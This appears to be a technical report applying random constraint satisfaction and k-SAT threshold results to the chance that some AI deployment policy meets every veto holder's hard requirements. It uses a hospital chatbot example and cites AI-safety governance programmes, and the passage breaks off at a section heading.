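# Random constraint satisfaction and the chance that any AI policy satisfies every veto holder

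## Vetoes, hard requirements and the safe set

When several parties can each forbid an AI system, the system can run only in a form that none of them forbids. A regulator may hold this power by law, a customer by contract, and a developer's own safety team by company rule. Their objections may leave many permitted forms, a few, or none. Random constraint satisfaction, the part of mathematics and computer science that studies large collections of randomly drawn conditions, addresses how likely it is that at least one form remains and how fast that likelihood falls as demands are added.

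Suppose a hospital wants a chatbot for its patients and is considering three policies. Under policy A, the chatbot declines questions about medication doses. Under policy B, it answers them and stores the transcripts. Under policy C, it answers them and stores nothing. The patients' representative rejects A because doses are what patients ask about. The data protection officer rejects B because a question about a dose reveals a diagnosis. The regulator rejects C because nobody could audit the answers afterwards. Each of them accepts two of the three policies, but no policy is acceptable to all three people, so the hospital can't use any of them.

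Some terms make this exact. A *policy* is one complete way of configuring and running an AI system, and M is the number of policies on the table. A *requirement* is a hard condition: a policy meets it or fails it, and no merit elsewhere makes up for a failure. A *veto holder* is a party whose requirements a policy must meet, every one of them, before anyone may use it; n is the number of veto holders. The policies that meet all the requirements of veto holder i form that party's *acceptable set*, Aᵢ. The *safe set* is what the acceptable sets have in common:

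S = A₁ ∩ A₂ ∩ … ∩ Aₙ

In the hospital, the acceptable sets are {B, C}, {A, C} and {A, B}. Any two of them share a policy, but no policy is in all three. "Safe" here means only that nobody vetoes the policy. A safe policy may still do harm that no veto holder thought to forbid.

The safe set S is empty exactly when the policies that the parties reject together cover the whole list. The rejected shares must then add up to at least one, but whether S is empty also depends on how much the rejections overlap. If ten veto holders each accept 90% of the list, S is empty when each rejects a different tenth, but contains 90% of the list when they all reject the same tenth. If every requirement is a ceiling on the same quantity, such as the rate of harmful replies, the acceptable sets are nested and an extra party shrinks S only if its ceiling is stricter than all the others. Requirements conflict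 when meeting one makes another harder to meet, as can happen with a ceiling on harmful replies and a ceiling on refusals of harmless requests.

Keeping the old version of a system does not guarantee a way around vetoes. Teh and Goldberg (2026) point out in *Learning Lotteries with Minimal Stakeholder Violations from Membership Queries* that the old version is itself one of the alternatives, and that a single demanding party can rule out all of them.

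### Where the question arises

In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Skalse, Bengio and colleagues (2024) argued that developers of high-risk AI systems should provide quantitative guarantees and not rely on tests alone. Testers can find failures, but they cannot show that none remain. For example, ChatGPT went through months of evaluation, but users got round its precautions within a day of its release. The proposal has three components. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system affects the outside world, including uncertainty. A safety specification describes mathematically which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces an auditable certificate that the system satisfies the specification relative to the world model.

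The verifier checks policies against one specification, which many parties may have a claim to write. If each party has a veto, the obvious specification is the conjunction of all their requirements, and only policies in the safe set, which meet every requirement, can be certified. If the safe set is empty, better world models and verifiers can only confirm that every candidate fails.

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) funds work on this problem through Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme. Heitzig (2024), in *ARIA's Programme on Safeguarded AI*, told a mailing list of social choice researchers that the agency's founding thesis mentioned social choice theory, the study of how to combine many people's judgements into one decision. ARIA's call for proposals, *Safeguarded AI* (2024), offered £3.4 million to between two and six teams for up to 18 months from March 2025.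 Its list of open problems included how to handle "irreconcilable differences in stakeholders' goals, risk tolerances, and preferences".

Six teams received funding, according to the programme page for ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*. Markus Brill leads one of them, ASPAI ("Aggregating Safety Preferences for AI Systems"), with Niclas Boehmer, Paul Goldberg, Davide Grossi, Jobst Heitzig and Wesley Holliday. The team set out to build a framework that combines people's safety specifications into a form that a "gatekeeper", an AI system that monitors and restrains other AI systems, could use. The June 2026 version of the page marks ARIA's planned £18 million machine learning area as cancelled. The aggregation problem does not depend on that area, since any verifier, human or automated, needs to know what to check.

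Dong, Kraiczy and colleagues (2026), including Brill, Boehmer and Holliday, ask in *Where Should Society Draw the Line?* which options a society should consent to when each person approves some of them. They consider three reasons to block an option: too few people approve it, it places a disproportionate burden on some minority, or a clearly better option exists. They let society consent to any number of options, including all or none. The veto in this report is the strictest version of the first reason because it requires everyone's approval. A rule that requires approval from only a quota of the parties is milder.

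Disagreement alone does not show that the safe set is empty. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) describes disagreement about how AI systems should behave as "a fundamentally unsolvable problem". That may well be right, but people who never agree on the best policy can still find many of the same policies tolerable.

A veto differs from an ordinary preference because no gain elsewhere can make up for violating it. Alamdari, Ebadian and Procaccia (2024), in *Policy Aggregation*, look for one desirable collective policy for people with different reward functions, which are numerical scores for an AI system's behaviour. One person may get less than they wanted so that others do better. Choo, Goldberg and Teh (2026), in *Learning Unanimously Acceptable Lotteries via Queries*, instead describe the checks before a high-stakes release as gates, where one critical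 failure blocks deployment. The two views treat near misses differently. In an example from Teh and Goldberg (2026), *Learning Acceptable Lotteries via Queries*, a customer tolerates refusals on at most 10% of harmless requests. A deployment that refuses 12% and one that refuses 15% both fail, and under a veto they fail equally. Teh and Goldberg measure the size of the miss in that paper, because severity matters where safety is at stake. In their work on minimal violations, they instead count the parties who reject the deployment, because a small total shortfall can hide many parties whose requirements are each narrowly missed. Counting suits requirements that are truly hard, as the rest of the mathematics here assumes they are.

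### Clauses and k-SAT

To show why requirements conflict, we need to describe the decisions within each policy, which labels such as A, B and C leave out. We can do this with a constraint satisfaction problem, which consists of variables, the values each variable can take, and constraints on which values may occur together. A solution gives every variable a value and breaks no constraint. Here the variables are *design choices*, the yes-or-no decisions within a policy. N design choices give 2^N policies, so ten choices give 1,024 and thirty give more than a billion.

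A *clause* lists settings for k design choices and requires at least one of them to hold. The rule "if the chatbot answers dose questions, it must store the transcripts" is a clause with k = 2, because it is met if the chatbot doesn't answer dose questions, stores the transcripts, or both. k-SAT, short for k-satisfiability, is the problem of deciding whether some setting of the N design choices meets every clause on a list.

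Adding a third design choice to the hospital example, whether to have a pharmacist on call behind the chatbot, gives eight possible policies. The regulator will accept a policy if the chatbot gives no dose answers or the hospital stores transcripts. The data protection officer will accept one if the chatbot gives no dose answers or the hospital doesn't store transcripts. The patients' representative, who earlier insisted on dose answers, will now accept dose answers or a pharmacist on call.

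If the chatbot answers dose questions, the regulator's clause demands transcripts and the data protection officer's clause forbids them. So it must not answer. The patients' clause then forces a pharmacist on call, while the choice about transcripts stays free, and two policies survive. The third design choice has rescued the project. Choo and colleagues draw the same practical moral from a proof that no acceptable option exists: the menu is inadequate, and the developer should change the menu and stop searching it. (In their model the developer can also send requests at random to several versions of a system, which sometimes satisfies everyone when no single version does.)

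Then the head pharmacist gets a veto. The pharmacy will put someone on call only if the chatbot answers dose questions itself, because otherwise the staff would have to answer them all. The new clause requires that the chatbot answer dose questions or that no pharmacist be on call. Both surviving policies fail this clause because they put a pharmacist on call but don't let the chatbot answer dose questions.

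| Answers dose questions | Stores transcripts | Pharmacist on call | Who vetoes |
|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | no | patients' representative |
| no | yes | no | patients' representative |
| no | no | yes | head pharmacist |
| no | yes | yes | head pharmacist |
| yes | no | no | regulator |
| yes | no | yes | regulator |
| yes | yes | no | data protection officer |
| yes | yes | yes | data protection officer |

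Each clause in the example rules out a quarter of the policies. In general, a clause that names k choices rules out 1/2^k of all policies, because only one of the 2^k ways to set those choices violates it. Longer clauses therefore rule out fewer policies, so emptying the safe set takes at least four clauses when k = 2 and at least eight when k = 3.

### Random ensembles

The hospital has been unlucky, because most sets of four such requirements leave at least one policy it can run. Three design choices form three pairs, and each pair allows four different clauses, so there are twelve possible two-choice clauses and 495 ways to choose four of them. The eight policies can be drawn as the corners of a cube, with an edge between any two that differ in a single design choice. Each clause vetoes the two policies at the ends of one edge, so four clauses veto all eight policies only if their edges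 share no corners. A cube has exactly nine such sets of four edges, so the other 486 sets of requirements leave at least one policy available.

A *random ensemble* is a family of problems with a probability for each one. Here, each problem is a set of different clauses drawn from the twelve, and every set of a given size is equally likely. Counting on the same cube gives the whole curve. The *density*, α, is the number of requirements divided by the number of design choices.

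| Requirements | Density α | Possible sets | Sets that leave at least one policy | Chance of a non-empty safe set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.00 | 220 | 220 | 100% |
| 4 | 1.33 | 495 | 486 | 98.2% |
| 5 | 1.67 | 792 | 684 | 86.4% |
| 6 | 2.00 | 924 | 572 | 61.9% |
| 7 | 2.33 | 792 | 276 | 34.8% |
| 8 | 2.67 | 495 | 72 | 14.5% |
| 9 | 3.00 | 220 | 8 | 3.6% |
| 10 | 3.33 | 66 | 0 | 0% |

Worst-case analysis considers only the least favourable problem of a given size. For this cube, it shows only that four requirements can be enough to empty the safe set. With any number of requirements from four to nine, the safe set may be empty or may still contain a policy, and only an average over an ensemble can distinguish a 98% chance that a policy remains from a 4% chance. *Random k-SAT* is the standard large version of this exercise, with many design choices and with clauses of k choices drawn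 uniformly at random. As the number of design choices N grows, the chance that a policy remains falls more steeply as clauses are added. The decline eventually becomes a *satisfiability threshold*, a density of clauses at which large problems change from almost surely solvable to almost surely unsolvable.

The worst case can be much worse than the average. Teh and Goldberg proved that a developer who follows a fixed rule and questions only K of n stakeholders may end up with n − K more rejections than necessary, which is 380 if the developer questions 120 of 500. In their experiments on randomly generated cases, a choice optimised for a random sample of 120 drew, on average, fewer than ten more rejections than the best possible choice. The n − K excess occurred only in the example they had built for the proof. Because the random cases were synthetic, the experiments show that the bound is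 pessimistic for one kind of random stakeholder, but not what real stakeholders are like.

### From vetoes to clauses

Each veto holder brings requirements, or clauses, that restrict design choices. A policy belongs to the safe set if it satisfies every clause on the pooled list. The safe set does not depend on who brought which clause, so ten clauses from one ministry define the same set as the same ten clauses brought by ten ministries, one each. In a cruder ensemble, there are no design choices, and each veto holder accepts each policy with a fixed *acceptance probability*, p.

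Any pattern of vetoes can be written exactly as a list of clauses, because rejecting a single policy amounts to imposing one clause that names all N design choices. The list may be enormously long. The assumptions that can fail are that the clauses are short and that they are drawn at random.

Short clauses fit rules about components, such as whether to store a transcript. They fit less well when a regulator caps harmful replies at 0.3% of risky prompts, because nearly every decision in the system, from the training data to the output filter, affects the rate of harmful replies.

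The assumption that requirements are random is the more serious weakness. Real veto holders read the same laws, borrow one another's wording, look at the draft policy before they object to it, and sometimes give way. If every party in the hospital leaned towards caution, and all their clauses asked only for no dose answers, stored transcripts and a pharmacist on call, the policy with all three settings would satisfy any number of requirements. The random model can also overestimate the chance that some policy satisfies everyone, because a single party that wants to stop the project can write requirements that no policy meets. No one has measured how the requirements of real veto holders are distributed, so the 98% in the table applies only to clauses drawn by the model's random procedure. A hospital with four actual veto holders would have to find out how they arrived at their requirements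 before it could use that figure.

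## Independent vetoes over a list of policies

The crudest random ensemble has no design choices. Each of n veto holders accepts each of M policies with probability p, independently across policies and veto holders. The resulting formula is short enough that the effect of each assumption is easy to see.

Take a single policy. If p = 0.9, it gets past one veto holder with probability 0.9, past two with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, and past all n with probability pⁿ. Somebody therefore vetoes it with probability 1 − pⁿ. The safe set is empty if this happens to every policy on the list, which has probability (1 − pⁿ)^M. The chance that at least one policy survives is what remains:

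P(S is not empty) = 1 − (1 − pⁿ)^M

This derivation first multiplies probabilities across veto holders to get pⁿ, which is correct only if they decide independently of one another. It then multiplies across policies to get the power M, which is correct only if knowing whether one policy satisfies every veto holder doesn't change the probability that another does.

When pⁿ is small, 1 − pⁿ is very nearly e^(−pⁿ), and the formula simplifies:

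P(S is not empty) ≈ 1 − exp(−M pⁿ)

The chance that no policy is safe is approximately exp(−M pⁿ), where M pⁿ is the expected number of safe policies. Suppose the veto holders vote on each policy one at a time until one rejects it. The number of acceptances follows the geometric distribution, like the number of heads before the first tail when someone tosses a biased coin. A safe policy exists exactly when the longest of the M runs of acceptances reaches n. Cipriani and Feidt (2015), in *Rates of convergence for extremes of geometric random variables*, prove that the chance of the longest run falling short of n differs from exp(−M pⁿ) by at most pⁿ. For p = 0.9 and 132 veto holders, this bound is less than one in a million.

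The expected number of safe policies drops to one when the number of veto holders reaches the *break-even number*:

n* = ln M / ln(1/p)

At n = n*, where the expected number of safe policies is one, the chance of a non-empty safe set is 1 − 1/e, or about 63%. In *The Constrainedness of Search*, Gent, MacIntyre and colleagues (1996) proposed the same kind of break-even point for search problems in general. They defined the constrainedness of an ensemble of problems as κ = 1 − log₂(expected number of solutions)/N, where N is the number of yes-or-no decisions that specify a candidate. They conjectured that problems change from mostly solvable to mostly unsolvable near κ = 1. For the list of policies, the expected number of solutions is M pⁿ and N is log₂ M, so κ = n/n*.

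### A list of a million policies

Twenty binary design choices give M = 2^20, or 1,048,576 policies. If each veto holder accepts a policy with probability 0.9, then n* = 13.86/0.105, or about 132. The figures below are this report's own calculations from the formula and do not describe any actual group of veto holders.

| Veto holders | Expected number of safe policies | Chance of a non-empty safe set |
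|---|---|---|
| 110 | 9.7 | 99.99% |
| 117 | 4.6 | 99% |
| 132 | 0.96 | 62% |
| 150 | 0.14 | 13% |
| 176 | 0.009 | 0.9% |

Adding about 58 veto holders lowers the chance from 99% to 1%, however long the list is. The chance is 99% when the expected number of safe policies is 4.6 and 1% when it is 0.01, which is about 458 times smaller. Each veto holder multiplies the expected number by 0.9, so a reduction that large takes about 58 of them. The length of the list affects only where the fall begins. With a hundred design choices, n* is 658 and the fall runs from about 643 to 702 veto holders. On a graph scaled to n*, this fall looks much steeper than the one for twenty design choices. Even at the steepest point, though, one more veto holder lowers the chance by no more than about four percentage points.

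The chance that some policy is safe is at most the expected number of safe policies, which is called the *first-moment bound*. Past n*, once that expected number is well below one, the two are nearly equal, so each further veto holder multiplies the chance by about p. In the example, every 22 extra veto holders cut the chance to about a tenth, from 0.9% with 176 veto holders to 0.09% with 198.

Lengthening the list raises n* slowly. Doubling the number of policies, for example from one million to two million, adds only about 6.6 to n*, because 6.6 more veto holders at p = 0.9 are enough to halve the expected number of policies that satisfy everyone. Doubling the number of design choices from 20 to 40 doubles n* to 263, but it also squares the length of the list.

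When veto holders are stricter, far fewer of them are needed to eliminate every policy. At p = 0.5, n* for the same million policies is 20, and adding only nine veto holders lowers the chance that any policy survives from 99% to 1%. At p = 0.99, n* is about 1,379. If the parties' acceptance probabilities differ, a policy's survival probability is their product, so one party who accepts half of the list reduces it as much as 6.6 parties who each accept 90%.

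### Ten vetoes that leave nothing

If ten veto holders each accept a policy with probability p = 0.9, independently of one another, about 35% of the list should survive, or some 366,000 policies. Without independence, the share could be as high as 90%, if all ten reject the same tenth of the list, or as low as zero, if each rejects a different tenth.

| What each of the ten rejects | Share of the list that survives |
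|---|---|
| The same tenth | 90% |
| A tenth chosen at random, independently of the others | 35% |
| A different tenth | 0% |

Suppose the policies differ in, among other things, which of ten companies hosts the chatbot, and a different veto holder objects to each company. Every policy names a host, so every policy has at least one veto holder who rejects it. Adding design choices about transcripts or pharmacists lengthens the list, but every policy on it is still vetoed. The formula for independent vetoes gives this outcome a probability with about 195,000 zeros after the decimal point, so the formula can be badly wrong when the parties' objections follow a pattern.

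Szufa, Faliszewski and colleagues (2022), in *How to Sample Approval Elections?*, treat identical votes and independent votes as the extremes of agreement among voters and expect elections to lie between them. That seems a reasonable guess for ordinary elections, but the ten objectors fall outside this range because they agree less than they would by chance. Their rejections add up to exactly the whole list, and Hervé Moulin's limit on veto power keeps the parties' combined vetoes just below that total.

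### How the assumptions fare on real lists

Voting researchers call this model *p-impartial culture* and use it to generate artificial elections, with voters in place of veto holders and candidates in place of policies. It has a poor reputation, as does its counterpart for ranked votes, in which every ranking is equally likely. In *Guide to Numerical Experiments on Elections in Computational Social Choice*, Boehmer, Faliszewski and colleagues (2024) call the ranked version "highly unrealistic". They were worried to find that 16.2% of the papers with experiments on ranked elections used only that model.

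Faliszewski, Kaczmarczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Real-Life Approval Elections*, tested the approval version on 271 participatory budgeting elections, in which residents approve projects for their city to fund. They fitted several models to part of each election's votes, generated artificial votes from each model, and measured the distance between these and 1,000 real votes they had set aside. The model with a single acceptance probability for all projects did notably worse than one with just two, one for popular projects and one for the rest. Models that mixed several kinds of voter usually did better still, which is evidence of dependence between voters. But residents were choosing projects they would like, while a veto holder decides what to tolerate, so the fitted probabilities are weak evidence about p for AI policies.

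The finding that some options are more popular than others carries over as a caution, because a few popular policies can greatly raise the chance that at least one policy satisfies every veto holder. Suppose sixteen of the million policies have an acceptance probability of 0.99 and the rest stay at 0.9. With 200 veto holders, the chance of a non-empty safe set rises from 0.07% to 90%, almost entirely because of those sixteen. The average acceptance probability hardly changes, so estimating p by averaging over the whole list would miss their effect.

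US Air Force body measurements can be used to test whether multiplying the pass rates for separate requirements predicts how many people meet them all. In *The "Average Man"?*, Daniels (1952) looked for an average man among 4,063 flying personnel, using ten measurements that matter for clothing. He counted a man as average on a measurement if he fell within roughly 0.3 standard deviations of the mean, and he removed everyone who failed, one measurement after another. Between 24% and 42% of the men met each requirement on its own. The last column shows the prediction from multiplying those shares.

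| Requirements applied | Men remaining | Predicted by multiplication |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,055 | 1,055 |
| 2 | 302 | 266 |
| 3 | 143 | 82 |
| 5 | 28 | 6 |
| 7 | 6 | 0.7 |
| 9 | 2 | 0.05 |
| 10 | 0 | 0.01 |

The model puts the break-even point between six and seven requirements, but in the real data some men still met the first nine. Body measurements are correlated. Of the men of average height, 29% also had an average chest circumference, the second requirement, compared with 25% of the whole group. Still, no man met all ten requirements, although each one looked mild. Daniels concluded that a design for the average man would fit almost nobody.

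The error can also go the other way. Beck and Jackson (1997), in *Constrainedness and the Phase Transition in Job Shop Scheduling*, generated random problems in which several jobs must pass through several machines before a deadline. They estimated the number of valid schedules by multiplying, as if each constraint excluded schedules independently of the rest. The problems became unsolvable when the estimated κ was only about 0.2, where multiplication still predicted a great many valid schedules. For the smallest problems, with three jobs and three machines, they recalculated κ from a count of the actual solutions, and the transition came at about 1. The break-even principle therefore held for those problems, and the error came from the multiplication. Nobody can tell from p alone which of the two errors a given group of veto holders would produce.

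### Similar policies share a fate

Multiplying probabilities across policies is invalid even if the veto holders decide independently of each other. Two policies for the hospital chatbot might differ only in whether it keeps transcripts for 30 days or 31. A data protection officer who rejects one will almost certainly reject the other, so adding the second policy to a list that already has the first hardly raises the chance that the list contains something everyone accepts.

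If the million policies are divided into 1,024 blocks of 1,024 near-copies, and each veto holder accepts or rejects a block as a whole, each policy still survives 100 veto holders with probability 0.9^100, so the expected number of safe policies is still about 28. But there are now only 1,024 independent outcomes, and the chance that any policy survives is 2.7%, where the independent formula gives practically 100%. The average stays high because in the rare cases where a block survives, it contributes 1,024 safe policies. The break-even point falls by half, to 66 veto holders. The first-moment bound still holds, since 2.7% is less than 28, but it is useless as an estimate of the chance that any policy survives.

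Biologists have met the same problem. In *Percolation on fitness landscapes*, Gravner, Pitman and Gavrilets represent genotypes as strings of yes-or-no genes and study which ones are viable. They first assume that each genotype is viable independently of the others, then replace this with a model in which certain pairs of gene variants are incompatible. They note that in the second model the expected number of viable genotypes may be exponentially large even though the chance that any exist is very low.

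Not all similarity lowers n* this much. Gravner and colleagues also consider a milder model, in which genotypes one mutation apart sometimes have the same observable traits and so share a fate. If any two of the million policies that differ in one design choice have a 5% chance of sharing a fate, about 36% of the policies have no such partner. Those policies alone keep n* within ten of its original value. The large reductions come from large blocks of policies that share a fate. A design choice that no veto holder cares about creates such blocks, because it doubles the list without adding any separate fates.

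Requirements on a few design choices also make similar policies pass or fail together, and the loss then lies between these extremes. Gent and colleagues collected the values of κ at which several kinds of random problem stop being solvable. These were 0.96 for splitting a list of numbers into two groups with equal sums, 0.84 for colouring a network with three colours, 0.82 for clauses with three choices each, and 0.75 for finding a short enough tour of a set of cities. If the million policies behaved like the three-choice clauses, the transition would come at about 108 veto holders, where the independent formula still gives a chance above 99.99% that a safe policy exists.

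## Thresholds in random k-SAT and related problems

Mathematicians have spent decades working out the density at which a large random k-SAT problem stops having any safe policy, and some of the main results date from 2026.

### The expected number of safe policies

Take N design choices and αN random clauses of k choices each. A given policy violates a random clause with probability 1/2^k, so it meets all αN of them with probability (1 − 2^−k)^(αN). If Z is the number of safe policies, its expected value is

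E[Z] = 2^N × (1 − 2^−k)^(αN)

Setting E[Z] to one and taking logarithms gives

α = ln 2 / −ln(1 − 2^−k)

For k = 3, this density is 0.693/0.1335, or about 5.19. For large k, −ln(1 − 2^−k) is close to 2^−k, so the density is close to 2^k ln 2. Above this density, E[Z] shrinks exponentially as N grows. By the first-moment bound, the chance that a safe policy exists also goes to zero, so the satisfiability threshold can't be higher than this density.

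### Safe policies come in clumps

With 100 design choices and three-way clauses, E[Z] is almost exactly 1 at 519 clauses. Suppose some policy satisfies all 519. Each clause lists three settings and is violated only if the policy matches none of them, which leaves seven ways to satisfy it. In three of those seven, the policy matches exactly one setting, so about 222 of the 519 clauses depend on a single design choice. If those 222 clauses are spread at random over the 100 choices, about 11 choices will have none.

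The developer can change any of those 11 choices, and many combinations of them, without violating a requirement. The choice about transcripts was similarly free in the hospital's two surviving policies. So one safe policy usually comes with about a thousand others. As with the blocks of near-copies, the average number of safe policies comes mostly from a few sets of requirements that leave hundreds or thousands of them.

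Counting fewer policies per clump gives a better bound. The new count includes a safe policy only if changing any one of its "no" settings to "yes" would violate a requirement. Every non-empty safe set contains such a policy, because the developer can start from any safe policy and keep changing "no" to "yes" until any further change would violate a requirement. For three-way clauses, the probability that a "no" setting in a safe policy can change without violating a requirement is about e^(−3α/7). The factor of 2 that each design choice contributes to E[Z] then becomes 2 − e^(−3α/7), and the expected number falls to one at a density of about 4.67 instead of 5.19. At 519 clauses the new expected number is 0.004, so the chance that a safe policy exists is at most 0.4%.

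For large k, the same correction lowers the bound to 2^k ln 2 − (1 + ln 2)/2, plus a term that vanishes as k grows. Ding, Sly and Sun (2014), in *Proof of the satisfiability conjecture for large k*, credit this bound to a 1998 paper by Lefteris Kirousis and co-authors. It is only half a clause per design choice below the first-moment bound, but it turned out to be the correct value of the threshold.

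### Counting pairs of policies

To show that safe policies usually do exist at some density, mathematicians have to rule out that a few exceptional sets of clauses account for a large E[Z]. The *second-moment method* does this with the inequality

P(Z > 0) ≥ E[Z]² / E[Z²]

E[Z²] is the expected number of pairs of policies in which both meet every clause. If Z usually stays near its average, the right-hand side of the inequality, E[Z]²/E[Z²], is close to one. If Z is almost always zero and occasionally enormous, E[Z²] is far larger than E[Z]², so the lower bound on the probability that Z > 0 is close to zero.

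Consider two policies that agree on a share a of the design choices. A random clause rules out both only if they agree on all k of its choices and both have the forbidden settings, which has probability of about a^k/2^k. Both policies therefore meet the clause with probability

1 − 2/2^k + a^k/2^k

At a = 1/2 this probability equals (1 − 2^−k)², as if the two policies satisfied the clause independently. Most pairs of policies agree on about half of their choices, but pairs that agree on slightly more are slightly more likely to both satisfy a given clause. Over αN clauses this advantage compounds, making E[Z²] exponentially larger than E[Z]². The plain second moment method therefore fails for k-SAT at every positive density.

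The advantage arises because, in a random list of clauses, some settings appear more often than their opposites by chance. Stored transcripts may appear eight times, for example, and no storage only four times. Policies that follow the majority on each design choice are more likely to satisfy all the clauses, and they also resemble one another. Dimitris Achlioptas and Yuval Peres corrected for this by giving less weight to policies that match more of the listed settings. Balanced policies, which match about half of the listed settings, then dominate the weighted count, and pairs that agree on half of their choices again determine the result.

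With this method they proved that the threshold is at least 2^k ln 2 minus a term of order k. Earlier lower bounds came mostly from analysing algorithms that search for solutions, and they were too low by a factor that grows with k. Amin Coja-Oghlan and Konstantinos Panagiotou later raised the lower bound to 2^k ln 2 − (1 + ln 2)/2, minus a term that vanishes as k grows. This matches the upper bound obtained by counting fewer policies per clump.

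### Sharpness and convergence

The second-moment method often shows only that the chance of a solution stays above some positive constant. A 1999 theorem by Ehud Friedgut implies that a solution is then nearly certain at any slightly lower density. For each k and each number N of design choices, the chance of a solution drops from nearly one to nearly zero around some density α_k(N), and the range of densities over which it drops narrows as N grows.

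Friedgut's theorem does not give the value of α_k(N) or show that it converges as N grows. In principle, the drop could have been sharp at every large N while its location kept moving back and forth.

For k = 2, the threshold is exactly 1, as Vašek Chvátal and Bruce Reed, and independently Andreas Goerdt, proved in 1992. A two-way clause such as "no dose answers, or stored transcripts" means that if the chatbot answers dose questions it must store transcripts, and if it doesn't store transcripts it must not answer dose questions. Each clause gives two such implications, so αN clauses give 2αN implications among 2N possible settings, and each setting forces α others on average. Below α = 1, chains of forced settings die out. Above it, they can spread through a large part of the policy until some setting forces its own opposite and that opposite forces the original setting.

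Ding and colleagues proved in 2014 that α_k(N) converges when k is large enough. In 2026, Gaia Carenini proved this for every k ≥ 3, and an internal OpenAI model produced a second proof soon afterwards. In *The satisfiability conjecture for random k-SAT formulas*, Gamarnik (2026) rewrote the model's proof for human readers because he found the original repetitive and its main ideas hard to identify.

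The proof relies on *frozen* design choices, which have the same setting in every safe policy. A new clause leaves no safe policy exactly when all k of its choices are frozen to settings that violate it. If f of the N choices are frozen, the probability of this is (f/2N)^k. For example, if 50 of 100 design choices are frozen, a new three-choice clause leaves no safe policy with probability (50/200)³, or 1 in 64.

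Gamarnik first shows that, on average over the process of adding clauses, the number of frozen choices grows no faster than N^(1/k). The number of clauses a random problem can have before it becomes unsolvable therefore varies little relative to N. Gamarnik then divides the design choices into two groups and replaces each clause that ranges over all of them with one that stays inside a single group. This replacement never raises the chance that a solution exists, because frozen choices may be concentrated in one group, where a clause is then more likely to leave no solution. A large problem therefore remains solvable up to a clause density at least about as high as the lower of the limits for its two parts, which is enough to prove that α_k(N) converges.

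Neither of the 2026 proofs finds the value to which α_k(N) converges. Physicists had already predicted the values with the *cavity method*, a technique for disordered materials such as spin glasses. It groups solutions into clusters and estimates how many clusters there are of each size. The predicted threshold is the density at which the expected number of clusters falls below one for every size. Counting clusters removes the distortion that clumps cause in E[Z]. (The clusters also obstruct algorithms that search for a solution.)

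The cavity method relies on assumptions that nobody has justified in general, but Ding and colleagues proved that its prediction is correct once k is large enough. Together with the earlier bounds, this puts the threshold at 2^k ln 2 − (1 + ln 2)/2, up to a term that vanishes as k grows. Ding and colleagues do not say how large k must be, and their proof does not cover k = 3.

### The values for short clauses

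For k = 3, the predicted threshold is about 4.267. An analysis of a search algorithm proved a lower bound of 3.52. Upper bounds fell from 5.19 to 4.506 in 2000 and to 4.4898 in 2008. *Symmetric Rule-Based Achlioptas Processes for Random k-SAT* (2025) still listed 3.52 and 4.4898 as the best known bounds.

*An upper bound of 4.268 for the random 3-SAT satisfiability threshold* (Vorobyev, October 2026) brought the upper bound to within about 0.001 of the predicted threshold. The proof compares the random problem with a simpler one, in which each condition restricts a single design choice, and shows that at density 4.268 the smallest number of clauses that any policy must violate grows in proportion to N. The argument depends on the sum of two numbers, about −0.76119 and +0.76118, being negative.

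Large language models developed most of the mathematics. Lean, a program that checks proofs mechanically, verified the formal version, but Vorobyev does not claim that a person has independently checked every step. I expect the bound to hold, because a mistake would have to be in how the formal statement describes the problem, and that statement is short. The proved bounds for k = 3 are still far apart, placing the threshold between 3.52 and 4.268.

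*The random k-SAT Gibbs uniqueness threshold revisited* (2025) lists the predictions for clauses of up to five choices as the average number of clauses that contain each design choice. Dividing by k gives the densities below. The last column assumes 100 design choices and ten clauses per veto holder.

| Choices per clause | First-moment bound | Threshold | Status | Veto holders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
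| 2 | 2.41 | 1 | proven | 10 |
| 3 | 5.19 | 4.267 | predicted | 42 |
| 4 | 10.74 | 9.931 | predicted | 99 |
| 5 | 21.83 | 21.117 | predicted | 211 |

### A hundred design choices

With three-way clauses, the threshold for 100 design choices is about 427 clauses. If each veto holder adds ten random clauses, 42 veto holders fall just below the threshold and 43 just above it. Each veto holder then accepts only (7/8)^10, or 26%, of all policies. If the policies were independent, the threshold would be about 52 veto holders. With 45 veto holders, the expected number of policies that satisfy all of them is still about 10,000, although their 450 clauses exceed the predicted threshold.

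The threshold number of veto holders is proportional to the number of design choices (about 85 for 200 choices) and inversely proportional to the number of clauses each party brings. Clause length has a much larger effect. Adding one choice to every clause roughly doubles the threshold, because each clause then rules out half as many policies, but going from two to three choices per clause more than quadruples it.

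Suppose each veto holder offers pairs of three-way clauses and lets the developer pick one clause from each pair. If the developer picks after seeing every pair, each pair works like a single six-way clause, and the threshold rises about tenfold. The threshold may rise far less if the developer has to pick as the pairs arrive. *Symmetric Rule-Based Achlioptas Processes for Random k-SAT* reports that, for two-way clauses, researchers have shown that a choice between two clauses at each step moves the threshold from 1 to about 1.0002.

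### What a limit theorem implies for 100 choices

All these thresholds apply in the limit of large N, and small problems can behave quite differently. With the hospital's three design choices and two-way clauses, the chance of a safe policy was still 62% at a density of 2, which is twice the threshold for large problems.

The theorems give little guidance on how large N must be. *The Scaling Window of Random k-SAT* (Carenini, 2026) proves that the number of extra clauses needed to take the chance of a solution from high to low is at most of order N/log N. *Threshold existence for random NAE-k-SAT and random hypergraph 2-colourability* (Zakharov, 2026) reports that Carenini then improved this bound to order N^(1/2 + 1/k). For k = 3 and N = 100, that expression is about 46, but the bound multiplies it by an unknown constant. For k = 3, halving the range of densities under this bound also takes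 64 times as many design choices.

Vorobyev's proof contains explicit constants. Together they give an upper limit on the chance of a solution at density 4.268, but this limit drops below 100% only when there are more than about 7 × 10^24 design choices. Vorobyev therefore warns that the argument gives no useful estimate for small problems.

Upper bounds from expected counts hold at any N. With 100 design choices and 50 veto holders, counting fewer policies per clump gives a chance of at most about 3% that a safe policy exists. The bound rises to 26% with 48 veto holders, and with 42 it rules nothing out. There is no comparable lower bound on the chance, because the lower bound of 3.52 on the threshold holds only in the limit of large N. The figure of 42 is therefore an estimate of where the fall is centred, and it could be off by a few veto holders. Computer experiments, which first revealed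 the threshold, are a better guide to problems of this size.

### Other kinds of requirement

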